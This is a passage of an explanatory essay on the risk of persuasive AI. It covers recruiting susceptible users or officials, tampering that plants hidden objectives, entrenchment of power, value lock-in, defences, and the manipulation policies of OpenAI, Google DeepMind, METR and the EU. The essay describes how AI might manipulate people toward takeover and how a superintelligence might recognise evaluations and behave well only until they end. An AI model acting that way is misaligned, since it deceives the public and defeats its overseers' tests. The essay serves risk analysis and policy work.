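An AI that needed only a few people would not have to change a culture. It could look for people who were unusually easy to influence or whose jobs gave them unusual power.

For the first group, the size of the audience matters more than average persuasiveness. If one user in 100,000 would follow an AI into serious crime, an assistant with five million users in the invented country could recruit 50 people, and one with a billion users worldwide could recruit 10,000. Nobody knows the true rate. In Barnes's middle scenario for the early 2030s, 1% of people have donated to a cult that uses AI or regularly talk to an AI that promotes one. In that scenario, governments shut down the large cults, which encourages conspiracy theories about their motives. Most members of such groups would never do anything dangerous. The few who did would have to change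 far more than the participants in any experiment, who at most signed petitions or gave away small sums, and that change might take months of daily conversation. Police could infiltrate the groups, and members might quarrel or lose interest.

Officials are harder to reach, but fewer are needed. Suppose a dangerous order requires the consent of three people, and an AI has a 20% chance of persuading each. If they decide independently, it has a 0.8% chance of persuading all three. If it could try this with a hundred such groups, it would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. But the failed attempts would leave dozens of officials who could report it. Requiring several people to agree is therefore a good safeguard, as long as they decide independently. If all three rely on the same AI adviser, what convinces one may convince the others, and the chance of persuading all three could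 be closer to 20% than to 0.8%.

The adviser might also be working for somebody else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI, discusses tampering, in which someone interferes with a model's development to give it a hidden objective. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, and some fear that a small group could use tampering to gain covert influence over very capable systems. Others expect security measures to prevent this, and nobody has shown that it is feasible in practice. A tamperer could influence the officials through a model they already trusted, without having to persuade them personally.

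### Rulers and companies that entrench themselves

Governments and companies could use persuasive AI to keep power they already have, which is easier than winning it. They can do this even if most people don't admire them. A government needs soldiers and officials to keep obeying, and opponents to believe that few others would join a protest. If 70% of people dislike their ruler but each thinks only 10% do, the ruler may be fairly safe. An AI could therefore help the ruler by misleading people about one another's opinions, without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

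Barnes cites an estimate that Chinese party workers write 0.5% of the country's social media posts, a job that AI could do much more cheaply. In her pessimistic scenario, authoritarian governments test AI tutors over several years to see which best instil an ideology, and use pupils' conversations to predict who will join a protest. In her middle scenario, the tutors are only a little better at indoctrination than existing teachers. In her optimistic scenario, the state creates an AI celebrity to praise the ruling party, and people laugh at it. Nazi radio gives some support to both the pessimistic and optimistic scenarios, since it won over some audiences and put off others.

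Kokotajlo thought ideologies that were already large would have the advantage. They would have more money and data for building persuasive tools, and the tools would improve as more people used them. This would probably leave the world with fewer, more powerful ideologies.

Persuasion alone probably could not make such power permanent, since rulers die and their successors fight. Bales gives more weight to surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would reduce a ruler's need for soldiers' consent. He thinks disinformation contributes earlier, by making it harder for people to organise against the concentration of power while they still can. The persuasion would have to work within a few years, before an election or revolt removed the government. The main obstacles to a government would be free elections and independent courts. A company would mainly be constrained by customers who could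 easily switch to another assistant, though switching would probably be harder if the assistant held years of their personal records.

### Values that stop changing

A society's existing values could become fixed. Barnes observes that people generally want to preserve their ideologies and impose them on others, and that ideologies which encourage this tend to grow. But children don't reliably copy their parents, which limits these ideologies. If 80% of each generation keeps its parents' ideology, an unbroken line of believers has a 33% chance of lasting five generations. If AI tutors and companions raised that share to 99%, the chance would be 95%.

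Some parents might want this. Barnes cites surveys from 2016 in which about a quarter of people in Britain and 40% in the United States said they would be unhappy if their child married someone from the opposing party. AI companies might also contribute by accident. If they train assistants on users' approval, the assistants may learn to give people compelling arguments for what they already believe and weak versions of the alternatives. Kokotajlo expected many people to use persuasive tools on themselves to become more faithful to beliefs they already held.

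To fix a society's values permanently, a superintelligence would have to influence nearly everyone with power over the future. This could take generations, but a slow change would be harder to notice. Whether the result would be a catastrophe depends on how good the values were. A society that had fixed its values in 1700 would still approve of slavery, and people today may be making similarly serious mistakes. But few people would object to a permanent consensus against torture.

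There is little evidence that AI can make a society's values permanent in this way. Party loyalty barely changed in the experiments on feeds, but this shows that some commitments are already stable, not that AI can stabilise others. Making values permanent would require a government, a community or an AI to keep enforcing the same ones for far longer than AI companies now keep a model in service. Contact between communities would make this harder, as would letting children use assistants their parents had not chosen.

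### Doubts about persuasion as the cause

A superintelligence that could change a whole culture could probably also hack computers and invent weapons, and either might get it what it wanted sooner. Barnes accepts this, and would treat manipulation as one of many tools for gaining power once AI can plan better than people. Persuasion is a separate danger mainly if persuasive AI comes first, or if people learn to give AI the right goals but still use persuasive AI unwisely. In 2021 she estimated the chance that about $100 million of extra investment could produce each of the following at least a year before AI could carry out long-term strategic plans.

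| System | Effect on about half of the people who use it | Barnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They trust it over other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, it influences their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They take its advice on matters they can't check, and let it filter their news | 30% |

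She called these "very made-up numbers". AI has since beaten expert persuaders in typed conversations, but those experiments did not test for any of the effects in the table.

The usual reply is that persuasion could support a takeover that relied mainly on other methods. An AI that isn't yet strong enough to use force needs people to give it access and ignore warning signs, and persuading them is legal. Bales argues that a takeover that would otherwise fail might succeed in a weakened society. The AI could be less capable and less eager for power, because the attempt would be less risky. Barnes suggested that about a quarter of catastrophes involving AI with the wrong goals might include society-wide persuasion. This is consistent with her low rating of persuasion as a danger in its own right.

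Open attempts at persuasion also provoke opposition. An AI could avoid this by acting secretly, but the eight-week experiment suggests it would have to give up much of its influence, unless it promoted something people would welcome anyway. Rival AIs might expose a campaign, although this protection would be weak if one company dominated the market or if the rivals shared the same bias.

Institutions are another barrier, because they don't simply do what the public wants. Laws have to pass through legislatures and courts, and armies obey their commanders. Even one person's policy preferences may not match their beliefs, as happened with social media in the pilot for the eight-week experiment. This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI could win power by shifting mass opinion, but a weaker one to the idea that it could do so by recruiting the officials who run the institutions. Institutions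 that ignore the public would also be slow to respond if the public wanted AI restrained.

Finally, for mass influence to lead to catastrophe, AI must become much more persuasive, someone must use it for a harmful purpose, the defences must fail, and the damage must be irreversible. If each step had a 40% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be under 3%. Since there are several routes to catastrophe, the overall risk could be higher. But a society too disorganised to defend itself against persuasion would probably be vulnerable to other dangers as well, so protecting it from persuasion alone might not save it.

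### What defences can achieve

The conspiracy experiments showed that telling a model to be accurate makes it much less effective at promoting false theories, but it can still mislead people by choosing which facts to present. Barnes recommends training models to be truthful rather than to hold particular values, and not training them on customers' immediate approval. But someone has to decide what is true. She criticises the removal of posts suggesting that Covid came from a laboratory, and warns that even careful efforts at truthfulness could entrench present biases. An instruction to be truthful also doesn't help when the model's owner wants it to deceive.

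Manipulation is hard to detect partly because it is hard to define. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), people and AI systems told to change someone's opinion are likely to mix rational and manipulative methods, often with no clear line between them. False alarms would also be common. If one conversation in a hundred is manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others, only about 15% of the conversations it flags will be manipulative. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) says that AI makes deception faster and cheaper, while detecting it and tracing its source remain slow and costly. It concludes that no single measure will be enough.

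Testing a model before release avoids some of these problems, because researchers can compare its effects on randomly assigned groups. Google DeepMind (2026) describes studies that measure both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to. Some participants talk to a model explicitly told to steer them, others talk to a model without that explicit instruction, and a third group doesn't use AI. The researchers measure participants' attitudes before and after, as well as their behaviour. These tests are useful for current models, but a superintelligence might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

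Warnings protected AI agents from self-spreading ideas much better than warnings or labels have protected people from AI's influence. Telling people promptly whether an adviser had been right helped them more than warnings or labels did. Publishing an assistant's accuracy record might therefore help more than a label, but only on questions whose answers people can check, which excludes most questions about values.

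Governments could instead control who may deploy persuasive systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that cyberattackers can escape oversight by running open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, on their own computers. The same applies to persuasion, since a persuasive model can already run on a laptop, but that model would still need an audience. Controls on popular assistants and feeds would be easier to enforce than controls on the models themselves, and would apply where persuasion could reach the most people. They would also give the enforcer some power over what everyone else heard, so the enforcer would need outside supervision.

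### Company policies and the European code

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage policies, rather than as a core risk. OpenAI's announcement does not specify which criteria persuasion failed. Most of the effects of persuasion are neither instantaneous nor irremediable, but permanently fixed values would be irremediable even if they developed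 slowly.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess four risks in every case, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The code is voluntary, according to a statement by its chairs published by the Future of Life Institute, but it gives companies a way to meet their legal obligations under the EU's AI Act. The evaluation organisation METR based a sample policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the code. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", which covers both mass campaigns and the recruitment of officials. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the code's references to manipulation and democratic processes but considered them too vague,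 particularly on elections and civic participation.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian rules, accordingly lists harmful manipulation as a risk again. It sets out three levels of danger for each of the other main risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. Monitoring may well catch customers who run influence campaigns. It is less likely to catch a slight bias in everyone's conversations, and it provides little protection if the company itself is responsible.

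Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends protecting such models against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not the stronger security it wants for models that could automate AI research. Google argues that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. This is reasonable for a mass campaign, but less so for recruiting a few officials, which could happen quickly and out of sight.

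Google's framework also allows the company to count a model as less risky if competitors already offer similar models with weak safeguards. This could be a mistake when the risk is influence over a culture, because the effect may depend on how many people use such models in total. Each company could correctly decide that its own model adds little, even if all the models together change the culture a great deal. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research institute GovAI, welcomes the tighter security but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement and making few commitments about when outsiders will be involved.

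The evidence behind these policies has changed quickly. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the February report, classes manipulation as an emerging risk, on the grounds that AI-written persuasion matches human writing in experiments and that its use in influence operations is documented but not yet widespread. The finding that AI only matches humans is now out of date, because AI beat expert persuaders in conversation in later experiments. The record of the 2026 midterms is still consistent with the finding that use in influence operations is not yet widespread.

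The policies also deal mainly with deliberate manipulation. Both METR's definition and OpenAI's refer to "strategic" distortion, and Google's threshold concerns people who misuse a model. None of the policies clearly covers cultural drift caused by hundreds of millions of people using similar assistants. The European code does expect companies to look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could include cultural drift among these, but it would first have to decide which changes in its users' values were harmful.
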